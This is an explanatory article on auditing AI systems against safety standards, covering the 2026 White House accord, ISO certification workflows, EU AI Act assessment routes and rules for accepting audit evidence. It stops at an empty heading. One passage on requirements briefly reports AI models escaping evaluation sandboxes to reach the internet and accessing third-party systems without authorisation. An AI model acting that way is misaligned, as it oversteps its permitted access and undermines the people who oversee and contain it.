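# How Assessors Audit AI Systems Against a Safety Standard: Workflow and Rules for Accepting Evidence

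## What an independent audit against a safety standard is

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside assessor takes a list of written requirements, gathers evidence about the system or the company behind it, and states for each requirement whether the evidence shows that the system or company meets it. Investors, regulators and buyers have relied on similar audits of company accounts, medical devices and IT security for decades. These audits are only beginning for the most capable AI models, and six of the largest developers have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

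### The White House accord and its auditors

The promise dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the roughly one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable models. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. An internal team should check that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should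 receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company acts on them.

The AI accord between Trump and tech executives gives little detail about auditors. Their job is to assess independently whether a company's control and monitoring systems are "operating as intended", which apparently means as the company intends (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as industry self-regulation made official, with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" that leaves a tougher regime possible.

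The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines, and SpaceX has replaced xAI among the companies since September. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

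The order of those dates is odd, because the auditor arrives up to a month before the standard is in place and has nothing to compare the company with until then. An early start could still be useful, since the auditor could comment on the draft standards, but it would then have helped write the rules it later applies.

The wording also changed between September, when the auditor was to assess the controls, and December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement as saying the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This may be loose drafting by a press office, but the difference matters. A company can monitor a dangerous model very well, so an auditor who has checked the monitoring does not yet know whether the model is safe.

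Audit firms have also complained about the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary that the site tags with the audit firm A-LIGN, likewise calls for rules for auditors. It openly gives a commercial reason too, stating in its summary line that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who would undercut them.

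Both firms sell these audits, so stricter entry rules would probably bring them more business. Schellman offers accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* page lists several kinds of audit that an AI company might buy. But the gap is real. NTIA's *ecosystem requirements*, part of a report by a US government agency that doesn't sell audits, lists the certification of AI auditors as still needing development, and proposals for licensing them already exist.

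### The three parties

An audit needs an auditee, an assessor who examines the auditee's system or practices, and somebody who relies on the result. The audit serves this last party. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model cannot inspect the developer's training process itself, and the developer has an interest in what an inspection finds. The hospital therefore relies on an assessor who has access and, ideally, no stake in the result.

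Audits of US listed companies show this arrangement unusually clearly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for these audits, and the background to its older *Auditing Standard No. 2* traces the roles to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Management assesses the company's internal control over financial reporting and states its conclusion in the annual report to shareholders. An independent auditor then attests to that assessment. Under the current standard, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor gives its own opinion on whether the internal control is effective. Shareholders rely on the result and can read both statements.

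Under the accord, it is less clear who relies on the auditor. The audited companies choose and hire the assessor. The reports go to the board committee, which is part of the company even if its members are independent. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes publication, so customers and regulators would depend on what the company decides to tell them.

Even if an assessor has no financial interest in a company, its other ties can make the people who are supposed to rely on its work distrust it. Shortly before the accord, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some third-party evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

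### From requirement to certification decision

No assessor can give a verdict on "safety" in general. The work goes through a chain, and each link narrows the question.

The accord states that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed third-party systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own. But the accord's statement is too loose to check as a **requirement**, which is a single statement that the auditee must fulfil. An assessor would need something narrower, such as a requirement that the model's environment can open network connections only to hosts on an approved list during a capability evaluation.

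The assessor can then collect **evidence**, such as the firewall configuration, the connection logs from a sample of past evaluations, and the result of the assessor's own attempts to connect out from inside the environment. The company's written policy on network isolation is also evidence, but it is weaker because it records what the company intends to happen.

An **acceptance rule** is a written rule that states which evidence the assessor needs, how to examine it, and which findings lead to which result. In this example, the requirement passes if the configuration is in force, the sampled logs contain no connection to an unlisted host, and all of the assessor's connection attempts fail. It fails if even one such connection gets through. If the logs for half the sampled evaluations are missing and nothing else has gone wrong, the result is "inconclusive".

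That answer is the **verdict** for this one requirement. A fail is recorded as a nonconformity. A standard with sixty requirements produces sixty verdicts, which somebody must then turn into a single **certification decision**. The rules for running one kind of assessment are called a **scheme**. It specifies the standard, the procedure, who may assess, and what the assessor issues at the end. It also determines how many failures are allowed for certification and how serious they may be. People who rely on certificates often see only the certification decision, and two companies can hold identical certificates based on quite different verdicts.

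### Testing, inspection, attestation and certification

People in this field use the vocabulary of the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. Its umbrella term is conformity assessment, which means any activity that shows whether an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, an organisation or a person.

*Testing* means determining one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. Someone who sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and counts 973 refusals has carried out a test. The test report can be sound without including a judgment on whether 973 is good enough.

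*Inspection* means examining an object and determining whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, to general ones. An engineer who examines an evaluation environment and judges its isolation adequate has inspected it. Relying on judgement makes inspection useful where no one has written a detailed requirement, but the result is harder for a second engineer to reproduce.

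*Attestation* comes later. It is the issue of a statement that the object fulfils the requirements, on the basis of a decision that follows a review of the results. Anybody can attest. When a company attests to its own product, the ISO term is a declaration. When a body independent of both the supplier and the users attests, the term is *certification*. Every certification is therefore an attestation, and a company that announces its own compliance has certified nothing. (Accreditation, the formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial, has its own name so that people do not confuse it with the certificates that assessors issue.)

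American accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, for an independent accountant's report on something another party is responsible for. One example is a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security. The examination ends in a report with an opinion. Strictly speaking, there is no SOC 2 certificate, although vendors' websites may refer to one.

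Under these definitions, the accord's "auditor or evaluator" could be someone who tests models, someone who inspects environments, or an auditor in the narrow sense, who reviews records and interviews staff. The published commitments also do not specify whether the work ends in an attestation or only a memo to the board.

### What the standard is about

Even a proper certificate from a competent assessor means little until the reader knows what kind of standard lies behind it.

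Some standards cover a **management system**, which is how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, and companies can already be certified against it. The certificate is evidence that a company runs such a system, but not that any particular model is safe. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can identify a serious risk, accept it through the proper procedure, document the decision and still conform.

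Other standards cover a **product or system**, including AIUC-1 for AI agents and UL 4600 for autonomous products such as driverless cars. According to Desai, AIUC-1 certification involves technical testing of the agents, with retesting every quarter as risks evolve. Any AI product certificate covers only the version, configuration and uses that the assessor examined, which may be one reason to retest so often. If the developer swaps the underlying model or gives the agent a new tool, the product may no longer be the one that was certified. The certificate also doesn't cover the company's other products.

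In an audit of an **organisation's own claims**, the company states what it does and the assessor checks whether the statement is true. The claims may come from a developer's published safety framework, or from the "minimum internal standards" due under the accord in January. A clean result does not show whether the claims were worth making. A company that promises to review its safety logs once a year, and does so, passes, while a competitor that promises a daily review and misses four days gets a nonconformity. Financial auditing limits this problem because US auditors judge management's claim about its controls against a recognised framework that management did not write. The published accounts of the accord describe no equivalent framework, so its audits seem likely to judge each company against its own claims.

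### Correct verdicts and reproducible verdicts

Two terms from measurement describe how stable a verdict is. A check is **repeatable** if the same assessor gets the same result when repeating it on the same object under the same conditions. It is **reproducible** if a different assessor gets the same result when checking the same object by the same rule. A check can be repeatable but not reproducible if, for example, each assessor consistently applies a private idea of what "adequate isolation" means. AI systems complicate both because a developer may update a hosted model between two assessments, in which case the second assessor is checking a different object.

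Neither property makes a verdict correct. A verdict is correct if it matches whether the auditee actually fulfils the requirement. If the acceptance rule in the network example were to pass any company with a written policy on network isolation, every assessor would find the policy and pass the company, even when its model was out on the internet. They would all agree on the wrong verdict. An assessor can also reach a correct verdict that others would not. For example, a gifted tester might follow a hunch for a week and find a way out of the environment that four equally diligent colleagues miss. The tester is right, but no written rule would have led the others to the same finding.

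The rate at which two assessors disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. Suppose they each give a pass or a fail on the same 100 requirements and disagree on 20. Each requirement has a true answer, so exactly one assessor is wrong in each disagreement, and at least 20 of their 200 verdicts, or 10%, are errors. In general, if they disagree on a share *d* of the requirements, their average error rate is at least *d*/2. It could be much higher, because they could both be wrong on all 80 requirements where they agree, so agreement alone is very little evidence that their verdicts are correct.

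Scheme owners still have good reasons to pursue reproducibility. They can measure it by sending two assessors to the same object, but nobody can look up whether a frontier model's controls work. Reproducibility also matters to the people who rely on the result, because if the verdict depends on the firm, a company that chooses and pays its own assessor can shop around for a lenient one.

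## The steps of an assessment, from application to certificate

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its own assessor, and much of the procedure exists to keep that from deciding the result. Two standards contain the procedure. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers every body that certifies management systems, whether for quality, the environment or information security. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, vets certification bodies. The checklist its applicants fill in, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces long passages of both standards.

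The last column below lists failures that the clauses guard against or that follow from how the step works. The standards contain no figures on how often these failures happen.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and conflict check | Application, with the names of any consultants | Acceptance, or refusal with reasons | The certifier has already advised the client under another label |
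| Scope | Client's proposed boundaries, system version (for a product), edition of the standard | Agreed scope and criteria | The riskiest system stays outside |
| Planning by risk | Scope, complexity, earlier results | Team, number of days, audit plan | Too few days, or nobody who understands the technology |
| Document request | List of records needed | Records, and terms for seeing sensitive ones | The assessor works around a gap without recording it |
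| Readiness check (stage 1) | Policies, risk assessment, design documents | Written report with areas of concern | Stage 2 goes ahead because everyone has booked the dates |
| Examination (stage 2) | Records, staff, processes at work | Verified evidence | The client steers the sample |
| Recording findings | Evidence for each requirement | Verdicts and nonconformities | A failure goes down as a suggestion |
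| Factual correction | Draft findings | Corrected findings, list of disputes | Correction turns into bargaining |
| Independent review | Audit report, client's replies | Accepted file, or questions for the team | The reviewer checks only that the forms are complete |
| Decision | Reviewed file, recommendation | Certificate or refusal | The decision-maker signs whatever arrives |
| Surveillance and reassessment | Changes, complaints, old nonconformities | Renewed, reduced, suspended or withdrawn certificate | The system changes between visits |

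### Taking on the client and drawing the boundary

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job candidates applies for certification. It has to state what it wants certified, which processes it outsources, and whether anyone has advised it on its management system. The certifier needs to know about any advisers because an assessor who helped build the system would be assessing their own work.

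ISO/IEC 42006 bars the certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". Staff who once advised the client can join an audit after a gap of two years. The certifier may visit before the audit to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. This visit can easily turn into consulting, because an assessor who finds the client unready may go on to explain how to fix the problems.

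The client then proposes the scope of the assessment, and the certifier has to make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The key document is the statement of applicability, in which the client lists the controls it has adopted and justifies any it has left out. If the recruitment firm rents its language model from a cloud provider, the provider can stay outside the scope, but the firm's risk assessment must still cover its connection to the provider.

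The certificate identifies the edition of the standard and the version of the statement of applicability, but it need not identify a version of the ranking software. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling. A product assessor, however, must fix the version, configuration and uses at this point.

If the firm leaves out another product, such as a tool that scores video interviews, a buyer can find out by asking the certifier for the certificate's scope. In exceptional cases, the certifier may restrict that information at a client's request.

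### People and days

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier works out the audit time from factors such as the client's size, its complexity and the risks of its activities. An annex to ISO/IEC 42006 gives a calculation for this. The certifier can divide the days among the team but cannot reduce the total, and it must add time where needed to check how the client corrects each nonconformity. Otherwise, an auditor on a fixed budget who found a problem would have to do the follow-up work unpaid.

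The two standards treat technical experts' time differently. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes from audit time the hours of technical experts, who may advise the auditors but not act as auditors. The times in the ISO/IEC 42006 annex, however, relate to the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". One certifier could apparently count a machine-learning specialist's day towards the required total while another adds it on top, so the same client would get audits of different depth.

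Every auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. Auditors also need recent experience auditing management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the special competence criteria to how new this certification market is. One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging how a frontier developer controls its models. The rest of the team can make up for some of that inexperience, because the team as a whole, rather than each auditor, has to know the algorithms and methods the client uses.

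Team leaders are supposed to have trained under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people have done so yet, so until the end of 2027 (two years after the year of publication), experience from three information security audits counts instead. This means that someone leading an AI audit today may never have taken part in one before.

Assessors should then spend more of these days on the areas where a failure would do more harm. For the recruitment firm, that means spending more time on how it tests new versions of the ranking software than on whether it files its staff training records properly.

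### Documents and readiness

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, which relevant records the client will not show. These are likely to include source code, raw data and records of how well the controls work. The certifier then judges whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the client arranges access. This could be the standard's most important clause for AI developers, because they guard the material an auditor would most want to see. How well it works depends on whether certifiers are willing to turn away paying clients.

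In **stage 1**, the auditors mainly assess the design of the management system. They read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and ask whether the system would work if people followed it. They also check whether the client is ready for the full audit. The recruitment firm might have a good policy on bias testing but no one with the authority to stop a release that fails the test. The auditors would list this as an area of concern, which could become a nonconformity at stage 2.

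ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows a fairly informal result at the end of stage 1, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written report, which the certifier must review before starting stage 2. The gap between the stages depends on how long the client needs to resolve the concerns raised in stage 1. If the client changes its management system substantially in the meantime, the certifier may have to repeat all or part of stage 1. Someone outside the audit team can decide whether to proceed, but ISO/IEC 42006 includes this only as a possible safeguard, not a requirement.

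### Examination and findings

**Stage 2** checks whether the client does what its documents describe. Suppose the recruitment firm's policy is to test every new version for differences between male and female applicants before release. The auditor gets the full list of the year's releases, picks several, asks for their test records, and interviews the engineer who approved them. It matters that the auditor picks the releases, because the company representative who normally accompanies each auditor as a guide might offer a few well-documented ones to save time, and those may not be typical.

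The auditor must use interviews, observation of processes, and reviews of documents and records. The auditor may also use other methods, but these clauses don't require anyone to run the ranking software. The firm could test every release and still use poor tests. An auditor can object to them, because the audit must also establish that the firm has identified the necessary controls. But that judgement starts from the firm's own risk assessment, and an auditor with a year of AI experience may not see what is wrong with the tests.

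If the team finds an immediate and significant risk, its leader reports it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. Under confidentiality rules, the certifier may not pass this information to a third party without the client's written consent unless the law or ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it. Employers who use the ranking software could therefore remain unaware of a serious fault after the client and certifier know about it.

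If release 14 has no test record, the auditor records a nonconformity against the specific requirement and describes the evidence in detail. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids recording it as an "opportunity for improvement", a category for milder remarks. The auditor also may not suggest the cause or the remedy, for the same reason that consultants may not audit their clients.

The client can then check the facts. If it replies that release 14 was an internal build that no customer used, and the deployment log confirms this, the finding should change. The finding should stay if the client replies that release 14 would have passed the test anyway, because that only disputes the finding's importance. The team leader tries to resolve disagreements, and any that remain are recorded and sent to the certifier.

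After the closing meeting, the client analyses the cause of each nonconformity and proposes corrections. If a nonconformity is major, which roughly means it puts the whole system in doubt, the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the client's plan for correcting it. If the certifier cannot verify a major correction within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

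### Why the auditor does not decide

The audit team may recommend certification, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires people outside that team to make the decision. Similarly, in IT security evaluation under the Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates the product and a certification body decides whether to certify it.

Having someone outside the audit decide on the certificate reduces the effect of pressure on the auditor, who after a week in the client's offices knows the people a refusal would hurt and may be due back next year. It also helps because auditors form a view early and then tend to notice what fits it. A less obvious benefit is that it exposes gaps in the evidence. An auditor can fill a gap from memory ("they showed me that on Tuesday") without realising it, but someone who was never there has only the file.

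This also limits what the reviewer can do. An auditor might wrongly pass ten requirements, with visibly thin notes on six and notes on the other four that describe a complete and convincing sample chosen by the client. A careful reviewer might catch the six but has no way to catch the four. The reviewer also works for the same certifier, which has an interest in keeping the client. Separating the reviewer from the auditor therefore protects against one person's attachment or carelessness, but much less against the firm's commercial interest.

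The reviewer needs broadly the same qualifications as the auditors. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge, but only if someone else has reviewed the report. An AI certificate may therefore be signed by someone with no AI experience. That seems tolerable if the reviewer is good and the decision-maker is willing to listen, but the certificate's reliability then depends mainly on the review.

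### The working file

Any later check of the certification decision also depends on the file. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to keep the application, the audit reports, the reasons for the audit time and for any sampling of sites, proof of corrections, evidence of the auditors' competence, and the record of the decision. It must keep them for the current certification cycle plus one full cycle, or about six years for a document from the start of a three-year cycle.

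Those records show how the audit went, but a second assessor may not be able to retrace each verdict from them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for findings "summarizing conformity and detailing nonconformity", so a fail comes with detailed evidence, while a pass may get a line of summary. This is understandable, since clients dispute fails and hardly ever dispute passes. But wrong passes harm the people who rely on the certificate, and the records contain less evidence for checking them.

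A file that supports retracing would treat both alike. For the requirement on bias testing, it would contain:

- the wording of the requirement, the edition of the standard and the acceptance rule;
- the population, for example 22 releases during the year, with the deployment log that the list came from and the date of the export;
- the sample of eight releases, and how the auditor selected them;
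- a copy or cryptographic fingerprint of each test record, and the name of the person who supplied it;
- what the auditor checked in each record and found, including the missing record for release 14;
- the client's reply, the verdict, the reasoning from evidence to verdict, and the names of the auditor and the reviewer.

A second assessor could then repeat the check on the same eight releases, or draw a new sample from the same 22. A link to the company's dashboard would not be enough, because the dashboard will probably have changed by the following month. If the auditor also ran the model, the file must include the exact model version, its settings, the inputs and the raw outputs. Even then, the developer may have withdrawn that version, in which case the second assessor can repeat only the paper check.

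Such a file is expensive to make, and the certifier keeps it confidential because it contains many of the client's secrets. The second assessor is therefore usually a colleague, an accreditation body, or another certifier to which the client wants to transfer.

### After the certificate

The certificate starts a three-year cycle. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in recertification years. The first takes place within 12 months of the certification decision. In these audits, the certifier reviews earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits and changes, but need not cover the whole system. A full recertification audit follows in the third year. The certifier can also visit at short notice between scheduled audits, for instance to investigate a complaint.

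During these years, ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets the certifier maintain a certificate on the audit team leader's positive conclusion alone, without an independent decision. But the leader must call for an independent review after finding a major nonconformity or anything else that might lead to suspension. This means it is mostly up to the leader whether anyone reviews the leader's own judgement. Other staff at the certifier monitor the auditors' reports, which should catch some mistakes.

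AI systems can also change a lot between yearly visits. The client must report without delay any changes that may affect its management system. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new ownership, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not replacing the language model behind the ranking software. A firm could argue that its management system hasn't changed and has only handled another release. However, ISO/IEC 42006 tells certifiers to adapt their surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems, which gives them grounds to ask for notice of such changes.

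### The EU AI Act's two routes

The recruitment firm may also have to satisfy the EU AI Act, which classifies many uses of AI in employment as high-risk. The Act makes an assessment a legal condition for selling such a system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace this assessment, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit.

The Act has two basic procedures. Under *internal control*, in Annex VI, the provider gathers the evidence, reviews it and decides whether it meets the requirements. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. Under Annex VII, a *notified body*, an assessor that a member state has designated, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can also run its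 own tests and get access to the training data. It can examine the trained model only if other reasonable means have failed.

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who must use which procedure. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the rules for regulated products.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
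| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in other cases | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and migration | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product law, with a notified body if that law requires one | 2 August 2028 |

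So the recruitment firm needs no outside assessor, and neither do providers of the other uses on the Annex III list, except biometrics. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to those uses. The amendments clarify that a manufacturer of a regulated product does not need a notified body merely because the product contains a high-risk AI safety component. But a manufacturer that avoids outside assessment by applying harmonised standards must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

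The Act is stricter than ISO/IEC 17021-1 about changes. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, regardless of when the next one is scheduled. Changes to a system that continues to learn after its release are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

A biometrics provider that needs a notified body may normally choose any of them, so it can shop around. If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead. The amendments narrow the provider's choice for some large companies. If a provider builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for any third-party assessment. The Commission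 entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly but no longer hires it. This arrangement doesn't cover AI products under the Annex I safety laws that would qualify only because they are built on the provider's own model.

### Late standards and later dates

The dates in the table are postponements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the general application date was originally 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to late standards and late national frameworks for conformity assessment.

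A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for AI providers, was in place by October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect on 14 October.

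The others are still in development. The draft on cybersecurity has been out for comment since May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a publication date in January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from the responsible committee, but its examples include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. Neither would help an assessor decide whether a high-risk system is accurate or secure.

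CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up the work by skipping the final formal vote if the earlier consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation are then held until the next version of the standard, so assessors may have to apply wording that someone has already shown to be defective. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman asked the Commission in November 2026 to be more open about how the standards are developed.

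EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management but not the technical requirements for the system itself. Until harmonised standards cover those requirements, a biometrics provider has to use a notified body, unless the Commission issues common specifications. Once the standards are complete, the provider can assess itself, which would mean fewer independent assessments.

Notified bodies already designated under the product safety laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in regulated products begin to apply.

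## What makes evidence sufficient

An auditor who has read eight test records and interviewed the engineer who approved them has to decide whether that evidence is enough. Financial auditors have detailed rules for this decision. They test evidence for **sufficiency** (its quantity) and **appropriateness** (its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability).

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules in ISA 500. Countries can adapt it, and the Irish version is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023). Auditors of US listed companies follow PCAOB's *AS 1105*. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants uses the same two terms in its attestation standards, which accountants follow in SOC 2 examinations.

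### How much and how good

An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is of better quality. In accounting, the risk is mainly that the figures are wrong by an amount that matters. The recruitment firm's assessor should likewise collect more evidence about bias testing than about the filing of training records, because wrongly passing the firm on bias testing could harm thousands of applicants. If the assessor can rerun a few of the bias tests and reproduce the firm's figures, those reruns can replace many interviews.

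Under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality (ISA 500 uses the milder "may not"). If forty engineers all tell the assessor that bias testing takes place, they may all be repeating the same training slide. Agreement between different sources is stronger evidence, for example when the deployment log, an engineer's account and a customer's copy of the test results all match.

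In the extreme case, evidence is irrelevant, and no amount of it is sufficient. Suppose the firm would have a written policy on bias testing whether or not it tested anything. Finding the policy then doesn't change the odds that the firm tests its software, and neither does finding a hundred more documents like it.

Relevance is easy to misjudge because it depends on which records the auditor starts from. ISA 500 gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a company has left debts out of its accounts. Checking the recorded debts won't reveal the missing ones, so the auditor should look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements, and check that each debt appears in the accounts. Similarly, an assessor who wants to know whether an AI developer records all its safety incidents should start from monitoring alerts or customer complaints and trace them to the incident register,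 rather than draw a sample from the register.

A piece of evidence can be relevant to one question but not to another. Counting the stock in a warehouse shows that the stock exists, but not what it is worth. Under AS 1105, relevance also depends on timing and level of detail. Logs from March are weak evidence about a control in November, and an average error rate for all applicants can hide a high rate for one group.

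Neither standard contains a formula for how much evidence is enough. ISA 500 leaves this to professional judgement, so two competent auditors can stop gathering evidence at different points without breaking a rule.

### The usual ranking and its exceptions

Both standards compare kinds of evidence in pairs. What the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than what the auditor infers or hears about. Outside sources are better than the company's own, and originals are better than copies. ISA 500 also puts documents above oral statements. Assessors often combine these comparisons into one ranking:

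1. the assessor's own observation, and **re-performance**, in which the assessor carries out the auditee's check again;
2. information from independent outside sources;
3. the auditee's records;
4. oral statements by the auditee's staff.

This ranking is a reasonable place to start, but each rank has exceptions. Observation covers only what happens while the assessor is watching, and people may work differently when watched. An engineer who follows the release checklist on audit day may skip half of it when busy. Re-performance avoids that problem but repeats any flaw in the original check.

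An outside source may be less reliable if it knows little about the subject or if the company has influence over it. For example, a security firm is only partly independent if the company hired it and it hopes to be hired again. If the firm's report contains disclaimers, AS 1105 requires the auditor to consider how they affect the report's reliability.

The auditee's records vary most in reliability. Both standards treat them as more reliable when the auditee has effective controls over how it produces and keeps them. A log that a server writes automatically and engineers cannot edit may be better evidence than an outside consultant's letter. A spreadsheet filled in the week before the audit is closer in reliability to an oral statement.

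Oral statements are weak evidence that a control works, and under both standards they are not normally enough on their own. However, they can be strong evidence that a control does not work. If the engineer in charge of bias testing admits that the team did not test release 14, the assessor has little reason to doubt it, since the admission is against the engineer's own interest.

Evidence also includes whatever contradicts the auditee's claims. When two sources conflict, both standards require the auditor to investigate further, not just accept the higher-ranked source. For example, if the log shows a test on 3 May but the engineer remembers none, an automatic job may have started that day and crashed.

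The IAASB's draft revision of ISA 500 would require auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which the current text requires them only to "consider". AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian summary, lists five attributes of reliability in the draft: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which attributes matter in each case. They would also have to obtain evidence about the information's reliability, for example by testing the controls over it.

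The draft is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the last quarter of 2027. The standard would apply to financial periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so probably from 2029. AI assurance is at an earlier stage. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists "AI and cybersecurity assurance" among the new matters the board proposed in June to add to its technology catalogue.

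### Examine, interview, test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more detailed method, which it wrote for checking security and privacy controls. The definitions here come from Revision 4 of NIST's *SP 800-53A*. Revision 5 replaced it in January 2022, but newer NIST guidance still uses the same three methods:

- To **examine** is to read documents or to watch activities and mechanisms.
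- To **interview** is to question individuals or groups.
- To **test** is to run something under set conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

Each method has two settings. **Depth** is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and **coverage** is the number and kinds of items and people it includes. Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive. Basic work should show that a control is in place and free of obvious errors. Focused work should give more reason to believe that the control is correct and operates as intended. Comprehensive work should give still more reason to believe this, and also that the control operates consistently over time.

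NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* makes these vague descriptions more concrete. A basic assessor "reviews" a document for required content and obvious mistakes, a focused assessor "studies" it in more depth, and a comprehensive assessor "analyzes" whether it is correct, complete and consistent. For tests, depth depends on what the tester knows. A basic (black-box) tester knows nothing about the internal structure, a focused (grey-box) tester knows some of the design, and a comprehensive (white-box) tester has detailed designs and material such as source code.

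Basic coverage requires a representative sample. Focused coverage adds the specific items that matter most. Comprehensive coverage requires a "sufficiently large" sample but sets no number. An assessor who uses focused coverage should keep the representative sample separate from the specifically chosen items. Under AS 1105, auditors cannot project results from items they chose for being risky or unusual onto the remaining items.

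An organisation first decides how much assurance it needs, based on what the system does and the consequences of a failure. It then sets the levels of depth and coverage for each method. The two levels can differ, so a team could examine three servers thoroughly or three hundred briefly. Assessors select methods and objects for each control from a list. They can save time by checking related controls together, since one configuration review can provide evidence for several requirements. They also have to consider whether a test could take down a live system.

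In NIST's procedure, the organisation that sets the levels also tells the assessors which items to examine. This makes sense when an agency wants to learn about its own systems. In an independent audit, it would let the auditee steer the sample, so the scheme or the people who rely on the result should probably set the levels instead.

### One access control at three levels

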